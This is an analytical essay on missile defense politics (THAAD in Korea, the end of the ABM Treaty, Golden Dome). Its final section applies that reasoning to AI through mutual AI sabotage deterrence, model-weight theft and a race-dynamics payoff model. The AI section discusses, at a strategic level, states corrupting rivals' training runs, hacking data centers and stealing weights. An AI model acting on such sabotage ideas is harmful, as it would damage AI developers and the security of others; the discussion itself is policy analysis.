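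Sankaran and Fearey placed their hypothetical radar at Pyeongtaek, near Seoul. The actual site, in Seongju county, is roughly 150 kilometers farther southeast, which strengthens their case. They also noted that American satellites could already track a missile by the heat of its engines. The radar could therefore add important information only after the engines burned out, when the warhead was a smaller and colder target.

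The two sides differ most over how strongly a warhead reflects radar, which engineers express as an area called the radar cross-section. An echo weakens with the fourth power of distance, so the range grows only with the fourth root of the cross-section:

range = 800 km × (cross-section ÷ 0.01 m²)^¼

In Sankaran and Fearey's generous case, the warhead's radar cross-section would have to be about 0.12 square meters, or twelve times their figure, for the range to reach 1,500 kilometers. In their realistic case, it would have to be 39 times their figure. Li objected that calculations like theirs use the cross-section of a warhead's smooth nose, while a radar in Korea would face its uneven back. He gave no figure for the back, so he did not show that the range was 1,500 kilometers, but Sankaran and Fearey did not rule it out either, since they considered no cross-section above 0.025 square meters.

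Telling a warhead from a decoy takes a stronger signal than detecting a warhead. Sankaran and Fearey considered signals up to five times as strong as the minimum, which would cut the range by about a third. Even if Wu's figure of 1,500 kilometers was right, the radar might be able to tell warheads from decoys only within about 1,000 kilometers. Early warning is therefore a more plausible danger than seeing through decoys, which Wu had earlier called China's "red line."

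The two sides also disagreed about how the radar would operate. In terminal mode it guides THAAD's own interceptors. In forward-based mode it detects missiles early in their flight and passes precise tracks to the wider American system, as the Missile Defense Agency's *Army Navy / Transportable Radar Surveillance (AN/TPY-2)* (2016) explains. American officials said the radar in South Korea would work in terminal mode, which has a shorter range. But the two modes use the same hardware, and Watts reports that changing the software may take no more than eight hours. Chance, in *THAAD Deployment in South Korea*, cites the MIT physicist Ted Postol's view that the radar has no separate modes and does both jobs at once.

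If the modes are separate, THAAD's interceptors would be largely useless while the radar was in forward-based mode. The United States would be very unlikely to switch to that mode during a war with North Korea. It might switch during a crisis with China while Korea was quiet, which is the case Chinese planners would care about.

Chinese analysts had good reason to think such a radar could help defend the United States. The Strategist describes a test in December 2008 in which an AN/TPY-2 at Juneau, Alaska, helped track a long-range target for an interceptor. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Shielded from Oversight* (2016) lists the forward-based version among the main ground radars used for homeland defense. Watts did not dispute this, but argued that one more radar would add little because the United States already had two in Japan, along with satellites, radar ships and a large radar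 on a floating platform. Li would presumably reply that a radar in South Korea has an unusually good view of warheads from behind.

Watts also argued that 44 interceptors with a poor test record could not stop a large Chinese attack, but Wu was worried that they might stop a retaliation with the few missiles China had left after an American first strike.

Based on the published evidence, the radar was probably a small threat to China's deterrent, but this would be hard to prove to either government. China knows how its warheads appear to radar from behind, the United States knows how well its radar performs, and neither can settle the argument without revealing military secrets.

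### The Green Pine proposal

Wu and Li both proposed keeping the THAAD interceptors but replacing their AN/TPY-2 radar. South Korea had bought two Israeli Green Pine radars, with a range of about 500 kilometers, for its own missile defenses. Wu thought a Green Pine could guide the THAAD interceptors and protect South Korea without threatening China. Li argued that South Korea would lose nothing by the change, because the AN/TPY-2's extra range reached far beyond North Korea.

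Two scholars proposed using an Israeli radar with THAAD, but neither explained how it would work with interceptors designed for an American one. Although the offer didn't come from the Chinese government, it would still have been a good test of China's motives, because Beijing should have accepted THAAD without the American radar if that radar was the problem.

Wu also admitted that China worried less about the present system than about an "unpredictable future" in which American missile defense would expand as fast as technology allowed, limited only by budgets. He took the decision on THAAD as a sign that the United States would ignore Chinese objections to later systems too. A shorter-range radar in Seongju would have done little to ease these concerns. Park's promise to Xi that the radar would stay in terminal mode did not reassure China either. A scholar at the Chinese Academy of Social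 Sciences called the promise "hogwash" because the Americans could easily upgrade the system.

The Strategist, published by an Australian think tank, accepted that such radars could help stop Chinese missiles but denied that this gave China a right to complain. It argued that no country is entitled to a second-strike capability, so China would have to secure its own. China may have no such entitlement, but its most obvious way to secure that capability was to build more nuclear weapons, as Wu predicted it would.

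### How China punished South Korea

South Korea was vulnerable to economic pressure from China because their trade came to about $235 billion in 2014, more than South Korea's trade with the United States and Japan combined. After the decision to deploy THAAD, China cut group tourism and shut many South Korean entertainers out of its market. Chinese visits to South Korea fell from about 8 million in 2016 to about 4 million in 2017. Lotte, the conglomerate that gave up a golf course for the THAAD site, had to close most of its supermarkets in China, officially over fire safety, and later sold its stores there.

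China also applied diplomatic and military pressure. It opposed United Nations statements condemning North Korean missile tests unless they also criticized THAAD. In September 2016 it held a naval exercise with more than 100 vessels in waters near Korea.

China's objections did not stop the deployment. The first parts of the battery arrived in March 2017, during the political crisis that removed President Park Geun-hye from office. Her successor, Moon Jae-in, had campaigned against THAAD. In June he delayed the last four launchers for an environmental review, but he allowed their deployment in September after another North Korean nuclear test.

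China and South Korea settled the quarrel in October 2017. South Korea's foreign minister, Kang Kyung-wha, told parliament that Seoul was not considering more THAAD batteries, would not join an American missile defense network and would not turn its security cooperation with the United States and Japan into a military alliance. The next day, the two countries announced that they would restore normal exchanges. China restated its opposition to THAAD, and the battery remained in South Korea.

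The recovery has been slow. China never officially admitted to restricting Korean entertainment, so it had no formal ban to lift. On November 18, 2026, Xi and President Lee Jae Myung announced that they had largely concluded a trade deal covering services and investment, including films and games. Ji (2026) reported from the summit, in *Seoul sees Hallyu ban easing, but K-Pop concerts are another matter*, that the deal does not guarantee the return of K-pop concerts. The South Korean news site iNews24 (2026) reported that Lee expected visits between the two countries to pass 10 million in 2026, compared with 13 million in 2016.

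The battery is still in Seongju. American forces moved its launchers to an air base in March 2026, during the war with Iran, and South Koreans suspected that the interceptors were going to the Middle East. All six launchers were back by June, according to The Korea Times' *All 6 THAAD launchers return to Seongju from Osan* (2026).

### Why China objected

Watts compared three explanations for China's opposition to THAAD. He dismissed the official complaint that the system would start an arms race in Korea, because Chinese writers also called it nearly useless against North Korea. He thought China was sincerely worried about its deterrent but overestimated the radar's capabilities. He concluded that China worried most about the American alliances in the region. Sankaran and Fearey also thought geopolitics was a more likely motive than the radar.

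There is good evidence that China really did fear for its nuclear deterrent. It had objected to American missile defenses for years, and in 2013 it protested against a second AN/TPY-2 radar in Japan. Wu and Li also described a specific danger and proposed a specific remedy, which they would have had little reason to do if the THAAD radar were only an excuse.

But the radars in Japan had no THAAD interceptors to guide, so their only job was the one China said it feared from the radar in Korea. China protested against them but did not mount a campaign like the one against South Korea. Li's point about the view from behind might explain part of the difference. A simpler explanation is that pressure seemed more likely to work on Seoul, which had hesitated for two years and depended heavily on Chinese trade.

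Missile defense also tends to bind allies together, because they have to share data and make decisions within minutes. Watts writes that Japan changed its law to let the prime minister authorize interceptions in advance, and moved its air defense headquarters to an American base. In November 2016, four months after the THAAD decision, South Korea and Japan signed an intelligence-sharing agreement that had collapsed in 2012 because of South Korean resentment of Japan's colonial rule. China could reasonably expect THAAD to speed up this cooperation.

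China refused American offers in 2016 to brief its officials on the radar, and a spokesman said that China did not see the matter "as simply a technical one." The refusal is only weak evidence that China's real objection was political, because a briefing could not have ruled out a later change of software or a second battery.

In the 2017 settlement, China resumed normal relations with the radar still in place, so the radar alone cannot have been intolerable. Kang's assurances dealt with additional batteries, links to the American network and an alliance with Japan. They would have appealed equally to a government that feared a tighter alliance and to one that shared Wu's fear of where American missile defense was heading. The two motives are hard to separate because the network would grow through a closer alliance.

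Bargaining explains China's methods better than it explains the original objection. China had privately asked Seoul to refuse THAAD long before it retaliated. But it kept its limits on South Korean entertainment for nine years after the settlement and began to ease them as part of a trade deal, which suggests the limits had become useful for other purposes.

Chance points out that each side's suspicion came partly from misunderstanding the other. Chinese analysts could not see how THAAD would help against North Korea, so they inferred it was aimed at China. Americans who could not see how the radar threatened China inferred that Beijing wanted to weaken the alliance. Some of the Chinese suspicion looks better founded now. In December 2026 the American commander in Korea, General Xavier Brunson, said the allies had set up a joint cell to plan how to keep other countries, "namely China and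 Russia," out of a Korean war. *USFK chief names China, Russia in defense planning* (Hwang, 2026) quotes him as saying the allies had not been doing this two years earlier.

In the disputes over the ABM Treaty and SDI, each superpower feared a shield that would protect the country most able to attack it. South Korea was not going to attack China's nuclear forces, and it clearly needed protection from North Korea. But China saw the battery as a possible part of a larger American system, so explanations about North Korea did not answer its objection. Limits on what the radar could connect to and on the number of further deployments came closer to answering it, and Kang's assurances included some of both.

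## From the end of the ABM Treaty to Golden Dome

China feared that the THAAD radar would join a wider American system, which would have been illegal under the ABM Treaty. President George W. Bush gave Russia the required six months' notice of withdrawal on December 13, 2001. He said the treaty stopped the United States from defending itself against "future terrorist or rogue-state missile attacks," according to the texts in the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Withdrawal From the ABM Treaty*. In the formal notice, American diplomats wrote that the country needed to defend "its national territory," a kind of defense the treaty's first article had forbidden. When the withdrawal took effect the following June, Bush (2002) said in *Statement on Formal Withdrawal From the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty* that the task was to defend against "limited missile attacks."

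Boese reports in *Bush Announces U.S. Intent to Withdraw From ABM Treaty* that Russia's president, Vladimir Putin, called the decision "mistaken" but said it did not threaten Russia. In May 2002 he and Bush agreed to cut their nuclear forces further. But in 2000 Putin had privately pledged to counter an American homeland defense with asymmetric measures, according to Raymond Wang and Lachlan MacKenzie's *Golden Dome for America*, a CSIS survey of Chinese and Russian reactions.

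The system that followed had only 44 interceptors by 2018, fewer than half the number the treaty had allowed at a single site. If it fired three at each warhead, it could engage only about a tenth of the roughly 150 warheads that Glaser and Fetter thought Russia might have left after a surprise attack. Lamb and Grego (2026) write in *Golden Dome Is Technologically and Financially Infeasible* that nobody has shown that any American system can stop even one long-range missile under the conditions of a real nuclear attack.

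Russian officials worried about what the program could become. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Golden Dome* (2025), they saw it as an open-ended effort to weaken Russia's ability to retaliate, and they asked for legally binding guarantees but did not get them. They did get a mention of the "interrelationship" between offensive and defensive weapons in the preamble to New START, the 2010 treaty on long-range nuclear forces. The Senate then declared that the treaty did not restrict American missile defenses.

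### Putin's new weapons

On March 1, 2018, less than three weeks before Russia's presidential election, Putin presented six new weapons in his annual address. In remarks quoted in TASS's *Russia makes rapid headway in making new strategic weapons*, he asked what Russia had done "apart from protests and warnings" and answered that it had worked on these weapons ever since the United States left the ABM Treaty. "Nobody wanted to talk to us," he said, in the translation in WHYY's *Putin says Russia has new nuclear weapons that can’t be intercepted* (2018). "Now listen to us." The weapons included a nuclear-powered cruise missile with practically unlimited range, a nuclear-armed torpedo, and Avangard, a warhead that glides to its target at up to 20 times the speed of sound.

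The State Department's spokeswoman, Heather Nauert, replied that Russia had been developing destabilizing weapons for more than a decade and that Putin was "playing to the audience," according to DW's *Putin pledges stronger Russia in election run-up*. That timeline also fits Putin's account, since the United States had withdrawn from the ABM Treaty 16 years earlier.

Avangard's history fits his story less well. The weapon descends from the gliding warhead of Albatros, a Soviet response to SDI. Dvorkin (2016), in *Hypersonic Threats*, dates the government's order for the project to February 9, 1987. An SS-19 missile was to carry the glider to a height of 80 to 90 kilometers. Work stopped around 1991, but the manufacturer reportedly revived the project in the mid-1990s, according to CSIS. Dvorkin lists flight tests in 2001 and 2004.

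American missile defense in general may have both started and revived the glider project, even though the 2002 withdrawal from the ABM Treaty did neither. Congress passed several laws supporting a homeland defense during the 1990s, and Russian objections were already complicating arms talks. A glider would also have little advantage over an ordinary warhead if Russia expected no defenses to evade.

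Russia's need for Avangard is harder to explain, since its existing missiles could already overwhelm the 44 American interceptors. Dvorkin, a retired Russian major general, thought the designers had probably chosen the low flight path to avoid SDI's orbital interceptors, which the United States never deployed. He also noted that the glider slows down near its target, where even a Patriot might hit it, and he denied that American defenses threatened Russia's deterrent at all. The Moscow Times (2020) described Avangard as relatively cheap insurance in case the Americans made missile defense work some decades later. That seems the most plausible motive, though Putin's speech, given just before an election, presented this long-term hedge as an urgent reply.

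### How much missile defense explains China's expansion

China has tripled its nuclear arsenal since 2020, according to Swope and Dalton. Golden Dome cannot have caused this expansion, because President Trump did not order it until 2025. The smaller system might have caused it, but that system followed a decision made 18 years before the expansion.

The Heritage Foundation paper *Strategic Stability in a Three-Nuclear-Peer World* (Peters 2026) argues that homeland defenses do not trigger arms races and cites the years after 2002 as proof. Peters is right about the size of Russia's forces, which Moscow agreed to limit in 2002 and again in 2010. But a warhead count does not capture Avangard and Russia's other new weapons, and Peters does not show that China would have built as much without American missile defenses.

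China's larger arsenal is weak evidence for or against the claim that American missile defense drove its buildup. Extra warheads would help China survive a first strike even if the United States had no interceptors. Wang and MacKenzie cite Chinese scholars who want to restore mutual vulnerability because they consider the whole American nuclear posture more aggressive. Peters thinks China is probably preparing to fight a nuclear war as well as to deter one.

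The kinds of weapons China has tested are more informative. In 2021 it tested a fractional orbital bombardment system, which delivers a warhead from orbit instead of along the usual arc. This is an expensive way to reach a city unless the attacker expects defenses along that arc. Missile defense therefore probably influenced the kinds of weapons China built, but its effect on the number of warheads is unclear. No Chinese archive like Kataev's papers is open to settle the question. Wang and MacKenzie expect Beijing to treat Golden Dome as "a vindication, rather than an effect," of its decision to expand.

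### The plan for Golden Dome

Trump's order of January 27, 2025, called for a defense against missiles of all kinds from "peer, near-peer, and rogue adversaries." It abandoned the position that homeland defenses were only for use against small arsenals. It also required interceptors in orbit that could hit a missile while its engines were still burning. *Nothing New Under the Golden Dome* (Lair, Lewis and Stein, 2026) describes this as more or less the same idea as Brilliant Pebbles, the rocket interceptors developed under SDI.

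The Pentagon has kept Golden Dome's design largely secret, so the Congressional Budget Office (CBO) estimated the cost of a hypothetical system that would meet the order's requirements. TWZ's *7,800 Interceptors In Space At Core Of $1.2 Trillion Golden Dome Cost* quotes CBO's report at length. The hypothetical system has a layer of interceptors in space, two layers of ground sites that each defend a wide area, and regional defenses that give the whole country some last-minute protection. Separate satellites track the targets.

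The space layer accounts for about 60 percent of the cost. A long-range missile's engines burn for only three to five minutes, so an interceptor has to be close by, at a height of 300 to 500 kilometers. Satellites that low cannot stay over one place, and at any moment nearly all of them are too far away to help. CBO calculated that the United States would need 7,800 interceptors in orbit to have 20 within reach, enough for two shots at each of 10 missiles. The thin air at that height would bring each satellite down after about five years, so keeping the layer going for 20 years would take roughly 30,000 satellites at an average of $22 million each.

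Cheaper rockets would not help much, because CBO already assumed a low launch price and launches made up less than 5 percent of the layer's cost. The United States would have to double the layer to counter an enemy that could launch 20 missiles at once from the same area. CBO's price for countering the first 10 is $743 billion, so each additional missile would cost the United States around $70 billion to counter, and the layer would fail Nitze's cost test by a wide margin. Lair and colleagues found that the number of interceptors needed depends heavily on how long the target's engines burn, and could range from several thousand to tens of thousands. They also concluded that Russia and China could easily develop effective countermeasures.

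The official and independent estimates differ partly because they cover different things:

| Estimate | Cost | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| President Trump, May 2025 | $175 billion | The system he promised within three years |
| CBO, May 2025 | $161 billion to $542 billion | Interceptors in space only, over 20 years |
| General Michael Guetlein, March 2026 | $185 billion | The Pentagon's undisclosed design, over 10 years |
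| CBO, May 2026 | $1.2 trillion | A hypothetical system meeting the order, over 20 years |
| American Enterprise Institute | $3.6 trillion | A more ambitious system, over 20 years |

The last figure appears in Wilkins's *There's Not Enough Money in the World for Trump's Golden Dome* (2026). Guetlein, who runs the program, complained that outsiders "just take the cost of a legacy system and they multiply it out," according to NPR's *Trump's proposed 'Golden Dome' estimated to cost $1.2 trillion* (2026). But the Pentagon refused CBO's requests for briefings that could have improved CBO's estimate.

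### Progress by late 2026

In September 2026 Guetlein gave the first public account of what the Pentagon would build. The Arms Control Association's *Golden Dome to Defend Against Decapitation, Rogue Attacks* (2026) reports that the first stage, due in 2028, would connect existing systems to stop either an attack by a state such as North Korea or a "coercive decapitation" attack, meaning a surprise strike on American leaders. A second stage, due in 2035, would add newer technology such as directed-energy weapons. The first stage is therefore much closer to the old policy of limited defense than to Trump's order.

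The first large tests checked software and the links between sensors and interceptors, according to DefenseScoop's *Initial Golden Dome tests focused on C2, software* (2026). By August, 12 companies had passed ground tests of parts for the space interceptors. Flight tests are due to begin in 2027.

Money may be a more immediate problem than technology. Congress provided nearly $25 billion in 2025, and the program's deputy director said in November 2026 that her office had committed all of it. For 2027 the Pentagon requested only $398 million through the regular budget, plus $17.1 billion through a separate bill that the Senate's Republican leader thinks is unlikely to pass. DefenseScoop's *CR not slowing Golden Dome progress, deputy director argues* (2026) reports that senators proposed moving $9.4 billion into the regular budget and demanded an independent cost estimate. Guetlein warned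 in August that the funding dispute put the whole program at risk.

### The Chinese and Russian charge

On May 8, 2025, before any of these details were public, China and Russia accused Washington of seeking a first-strike capability. In the text published by China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, they said such a strike could use precise conventional weapons, or a mix of conventional and nuclear ones. They also complained that the United States was moving medium-range missiles closer to them, and that Golden Dome would encourage "left-of-launch" attacks, which destroy missiles before they take off. Trump's order does call for the means to do this.

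Their statement of May 20, 2026, repeated that Golden Dome was a threat to strategic stability, according to a Reuters report in the Miami Herald. They also blamed an "irresponsible policy" in Washington for the expiry of New START, which had lapsed in February without a replacement. A new treaty faced obstacles besides Golden Dome. American critics of an extension wanted freedom to respond to China's buildup, and Russia supported China's refusal to join any talks. On the day of the statement, Russia released footage that it said showed troops loading nuclear warheads onto mobile missile launchers.

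A more limited system would not necessarily satisfy Russia and China. Lamb and Grego list the smaller attacks that some American experts want to defend against, which include accidents, North Korean missiles and "a ragged retaliation." A ragged retaliation is what Russia or China would have left after an American first strike.

### Alarm and doubt in Beijing and Moscow

Chinese and Russian experts are much less certain than their governments that Golden Dome will work. Wang and MacKenzie found Chinese authors who called it a "fundamental break" with earlier American policy and expected it to run late, go over budget and not last long after Trump's presidency. Russian analysts doubted that future presidents would pay for it. Sergei Ryabkov, a deputy foreign minister, said Golden Dome "must be taken very seriously" but was confident that Russian weapons could get through it.

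*China's Responses to the U.S. "Golden Dome" Missile Defense Initiative* (Van Oudenaren, 2025) describes an article on a Chinese state-run site about whether the system was a real threat or a "paper tiger." The article cited one American estimate that stopping ten missiles would take 16,000 interceptors and a far more optimistic one that 273 would be enough. It concluded that the United States was dangerous either way, because a working shield would threaten other countries' deterrents, and building a useless one would show that Washington was reckless and inclined to use force.

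No test result could refute an argument of that kind, but the argument suggests that the program's political meaning matters to Chinese observers as much as its performance. Wang and MacKenzie reach the same conclusion and expect both countries to speed up weapons they are already developing instead of inventing new ones. If that happens, it will be hard to tell a response to Golden Dome from a program that would have continued anyway.

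Van Oudenaren also found that Chinese critics faulted Washington for upsetting the balance without mentioning China's nuclear expansion or its reluctance to join arms talks, both of which contributed to the problem.

### The American reply

Peters, who supports Golden Dome, points out that Russia and China had been adding long-range missiles for years before Trump ordered it, so American restraint had not stopped them. He suspects some of their complaints are for show. He notes that the United States had a large nuclear advantage during the first 15 years of the Cold War and never used it to attack the Soviet Union. This is a reasonable defense of American intentions, but Chinese planners still have to consider what a later president might do with a stronger shield.

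Swope and Dalton accept that China and Russia may build weapons to defeat Golden Dome, but they do not think this is a good reason to abandon it. They argue that the United States keeps building stealth aircraft even though other countries develop ways to find them.

Both papers add that China and Russia have their own missile defenses. Russia still has interceptors around Moscow, and China has tested one against a medium-range target. But neither has announced a plan to protect its whole territory from long-range missiles, according to the Arms Control Association. Russia has concentrated on protecting its leaders, command posts and nuclear forces. Defenses like these mostly protect the ability to retaliate. Russia and China therefore do not object to missile defense as such, but their systems are not equivalent to the one Trump ordered.

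Swope and Dalton also predict that Russia and China would object to any strong American homeland defense, with or without weapons in space. The record supports this prediction, since officials from both countries have protested against 44 unreliable interceptors, a single radar in South Korea and a presidential order with no published design.

Even so, Moscow once accepted 100 interceptors under a treaty that limited further growth, and after 2002 it asked for another binding limit. The 2025 statement criticizes Golden Dome as "unconstrained." A small defense with no limit on its growth may therefore draw nearly the same protests as a large one, because rivals object to what it could become.

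Rivals' actions in response to the defense varied more than their statements about it. While the American system stayed small, Russia twice agreed to limits on its forces and developed a few unusual weapons as insurance. China expanded its arsenal during the same period, but it had started with so few missiles that even 44 interceptors could matter against those that survived a first strike. CBO thinks Russia and China could already overwhelm the $1.2 trillion system it analyzed, though they might add missiles to make sure they keep that ability. New START has expired, so no treaty prevents Russia from adding them.

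## The ABM Treaty argument applied to AI projects

The ABM Treaty deliberately kept the United States and the Soviet Union vulnerable to each other's missiles. *Superintelligence Strategy*, a paper published by three Americans in March 2025, proposes keeping AI projects vulnerable for a similar reason. The three are Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, a research organization; Eric Schmidt, who used to run Google; and Alexandr Wang, who was then at the data company Scale AI. Their paper is about superintelligence (AI that far surpasses people at nearly every intellectual task), and it is the main text that compares protecting AI projects with missile defense.

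### Deterrence by sabotage

Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) argue in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* that a state with sole access to superhuman AI scientists could develop new weapons, including better missile defense, much faster than its rivals, and might even undermine nuclear deterrence. If the state lost control of its AI, its rivals would still be in danger, so they have reason to stop the project either way.

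Rivals may also be able to stop a state's bid for an AI monopoly. Developing a leading model takes billions of dollars' worth of hardware, in data centers that are hard to put underground because they are so large and hot. A rival could quietly corrupt a training run, hack the facility, cut off the supply of chips or, at the extreme, bomb the building. A government that expected this would have little reason to try for a monopoly. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang call the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) and think it is already taking shape.

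Sabotage stops being a deterrent if one country can make its AI project safe from attack. A country that moved its data centers deep underground could try for a monopoly without fear, and rivals who saw the digging might attack before it finished. The three authors cite the ABM Treaty, which limited missile defenses, as a precedent for giving up such protection, and they propose understandings against fortified data centers. They also want countries to build data centers far from cities, so that an attack would kill few people, and to let rivals see some of what happens inside. To reduce misunderstandings, governments would spell out an escalation ladder that ranks hostile steps from spying to open attack.

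Theft of model weights is one step on that ladder. The authors consider security against a superpower implausible and think that pursuing it would raise the risk of escalation. In *On the Rationality of Deterring ASI*, a commentary on the paper, Hendrycks grants that such security would have benefits but calls it "a remarkably daunting task." He thinks it matters much less than keeping out terrorists and disloyal employees, and he warns that the time and expense would make American companies less competitive. American governments similarly built missile defenses against North Korea but not against Russia. They hoped Russia would believe that the defenses could not stop its missiles, much as Hendrycks hopes rival states will feel safer when they find they can still get past AI security.

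### Theft as a substitute for sabotage

Burying a data center protects it from bombs but not from theft, so the comparison with the ABM Treaty does not automatically extend to securing model weights. Wildeford and Delaney, two critics of MAIM, supply much of the missing connection in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*. They doubt that the first country to build superintelligence would dominate the world, partly because China could very likely steal an American model if it wanted to, and so stay competitive even if its own companies fell behind.

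Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* takes this further, arguing that if the country behind can keep stealing weights while AI progress accelerates, there may never be a large lead, and so no need for sabotage. A reader defending MAIM makes nearly the same point in a comment on Wildeford and Delaney's essay, calling weight theft "arguably a type of maiming attack" because it narrows the gap between states.

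A rival that can steal model weights can stay close without destroying anything. If the weights become secure, it has to catch up by other means, accept being behind or turn to sabotage. Hendrycks and Khoja make a similar point when they warn that countries with weak AI programs, such as Russia, might prefer preventive war if they lost hope of disrupting their rivals' projects or stealing their best models.

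Delaney concludes that anyone who prefers MAIM to an American race for superintelligence should want companies to stop short of the highest level of cybersecurity. Weaker security would let rivals see more of what a project was doing and disrupt it by hacking, which is less likely than bombing to start a war.

Stolen weights will not always be enough to reassure a rival. Delaney notes that China's shortage of computing power might keep it from competing even with the same models, and Russia, with its weaker AI program, is probably worse off. A short delay could also mean a large difference in ability if AI starts to speed up its own development, according to the comment. A rival that stole a model one month late might still be far behind, and it would have to keep stealing newer models.

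### Why secure weights could encourage racing

Secure weights could also speed up the race even if nobody sabotaged anything. If the loser can steal the winner's model, the winner's advantage is brief. Securing the weights makes that advantage last longer, so winning is worth more, losing is worse, and each country has more reason to hurry.

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), from RAND, presents a simple model of two countries trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can substitute for human thinking in most economic and military work. Each country either takes a careful path or races along a faster one that neglects safety. The first to build AGI receives a payoff of *A*, and the other receives *B*. If both choose the same path, each has an even chance of being first. If only one races, the careful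 one wins with probability *x*, which is less than one half. Racing by either country reduces both payoffs by *c*, which represents dangers such as war, misuse of AI and loss of control over it.

Suppose the other country is careful. Racing raises a country's chance of winning from 0.5 to 1 − *x*, so it pays if

(0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) > *c*

When this is true, the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma. Each does better by racing no matter what the other does, although both would be better off if neither raced. When *c* is larger than the left side, there are two stable outcomes, one where both countries are careful and one where both race, because each will do what it expects the other to do.

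Weight security affects *A* − *B*, the difference between winning and losing. Suppose each country would receive 100 points if nobody had a lead, and every month that one country has the best AI to itself gives it 4 points and takes 4 from the other. Let *x* be 0.25 and *c* be 10. If theft ends the lead after 2 months, then before subtracting *c* the winner gets 108 and the loser 92. If secure weights stretch the lead to 12 months, they get 148 and 52. On average, a country can expect the following:

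| | Lead lasts 2 months | Lead lasts 12 months |
|---|---|---|
| Both countries are careful | 100 | 100 |
| It races and the other is careful | 94 | 114 |
| It is careful and the other races | 86 | 66 |
| Both countries race | 90 | 90 |

With a 2-month lead, a country that trusts its rival to be careful does better by being careful too. With a 12-month lead, it races whether or not it trusts its rival, and both countries end up with 90 points instead of 100. Each extra month of lead adds 2 points to the benefit of racing against a careful rival, so racing becomes the better choice when the lead passes 5 months. The numbers are invented, and different ones would move this threshold, but in this model a longer lead always makes racing more attractive.

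Longer leads do some harm even below the threshold, because neither country can be sure what the other will do. With a 2-month lead, a country should be careful if it thinks there is more than a 40 percent chance that its rival will be careful too. With a 4-month lead, that chance has to be more than 80 percent.

If one country secures its weights, both have more reason to race. Suppose the United States has secured its weights and China has not, so that an American victory produces a 12-month lead and a Chinese victory a 2-month lead. The United States gets 148 points if it wins and 92 if it loses, while China gets 108 if it wins and 52 if it loses. Each therefore has 56 points at stake, compared with 16 when both were exposed. Racing against a careful rival now gains a country 14 points and loses it 10, so both race. The stakes are higher for the United States because it could keep its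 lead if it won, and for China because it would be further behind if it lost.

Abraham and colleagues also analyze a version in which the race goes on for many rounds until someone builds AGI. In the meantime, the countries earn interim returns from ordinary progress in AI. If each country sticks to one path throughout, both can stay careful as long as being careful earns more per round than racing does, by at least

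((1 − *p*) ÷ *p*) × [(0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) − *c*]

where *p* is the chance that nobody builds AGI in a given round. With a 12-month lead, this comes to about 1.6 points if *p* is 90 percent and 14 points if it is 50 percent. Countries might therefore put up with secure weights while AGI seems distant and find them much more dangerous as it gets close.

In repeated rounds, two countries could also agree to be careful, each threatening to race forever if it catches the other racing. Abraham and colleagues stress that this works only if each can detect what the other is doing. Measures that keep out thieves often keep out spies too, so a country that secures its model weights may need to offer inspections to convince its rival that it is being careful.

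The calculation assumes that governments decide how fast AI advances. If companies set the pace and mostly want customers and investors, the length of a national lead matters less. The model also assumes that coming first is better. Abraham and colleagues acknowledge that this may be wrong, because a country that comes second can benefit from the winner's work. Theft is an extreme case, because the thief lets its rival pay for the training. If theft were easy enough, neither country would gain much by going first, and securing the weights would change their incentives even more than the table suggests.

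Whether secure weights would set off a race depends on whether one has already started. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) says there was no such race when it was published. Its payoff analysis suggests that racing makes sense only if the opponent races too, as in the 2-month column. It warns that a country that starts racing could lead its rival to race too, making the fear of a race come true. In that situation, longer leads could do real damage.

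If both countries are already racing, each can expect 90 points on average however long the lead lasts. But a longer lead leaves the loser worse off, with 82 points after a 2-month lead and only 42 after a 12-month one. The loser therefore has much more reason to attempt sabotage when the lead is 12 months, and it may also take more risks with its own AI. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports this effect on risk-taking in a game where unsafe choices bring faster progress.

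### Whether a secure leader would slow down

Many people who want to secure model weights expect the opposite effect on safety. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness* that a comfortable lead would let the United States slow down at the most dangerous stage of development, while a lead of only a month or two would leave it no time to spare. Theft makes this worse, because a thief need not share the owner's caution and can carry on while the owner pauses to test a dangerous system.

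The RAND model can represent this if *c* can fall. Suppose the winner of a 12-month lead spends half of it on safety, which cuts *c* from 10 to 4 and leaves a 6-month advantage. Racing against a careful rival then gains 12 points and loses only 4, so both countries still race. But each can expect 96 points, more than the 90 they get by racing with exposed weights and less than the 100 they get if both are careful. On these numbers, Aschenbrenner is right if the countries would have raced anyway, but securing the weights leaves them worse off if exposed weights would have kept both of them careful.

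A country that is far ahead might not need to race. If racing raised its chance of winning by only 5 percentage points instead of 25, the gain would be less than 5 points even with a 12-month lead, too little to justify racing. The country behind might also see no point in racing. But a rival that can neither win nor steal can still resort to sabotage, and has more reason to do so.

Much also depends on whether the leader would use its lead to improve safety, rather than to build weapons or get further ahead. Hendrycks and Khoja quote Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, writing that "a temporary lead could be parlayed into a durable advantage." A Chinese official who read that would have good reason to doubt that an American company planned to give up its lead.

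Promises are unlikely to remove the doubt, just as they did little to reassure Moscow about missile defense. Delaney finds it hard to imagine anything the United States could say beforehand that would bind it once it had overwhelming power. He raises the possibility of building a limit into the AI itself, so that it refuses to help overthrow foreign governments and blocks attempts to build a replacement without the same limit. He suspects the United States would not want to constrain itself so tightly.

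### Whether anyone would carry out the sabotage

If rivals would never sabotage an AI project, protecting it from sabotage would take nothing away from them. Wildeford and Delaney think MAIM lacks most of what made nuclear deterrence work. A nuclear launch is unmistakable, but AI improves gradually, and the leader can always take one more small step without giving its rivals a clear reason to attack. Rivals may not know what a project can do even if they can see the building, and future projects might be hidden or spread over many sites.

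The attack might also fail, since the owner could rebuild a damaged data center or move the training elsewhere. An attacker also has to consider retaliation. Wildeford and Delaney point out that the 2018 American nuclear policy left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. Chinese leaders might prefer the risk of American domination to the risk of nuclear war.

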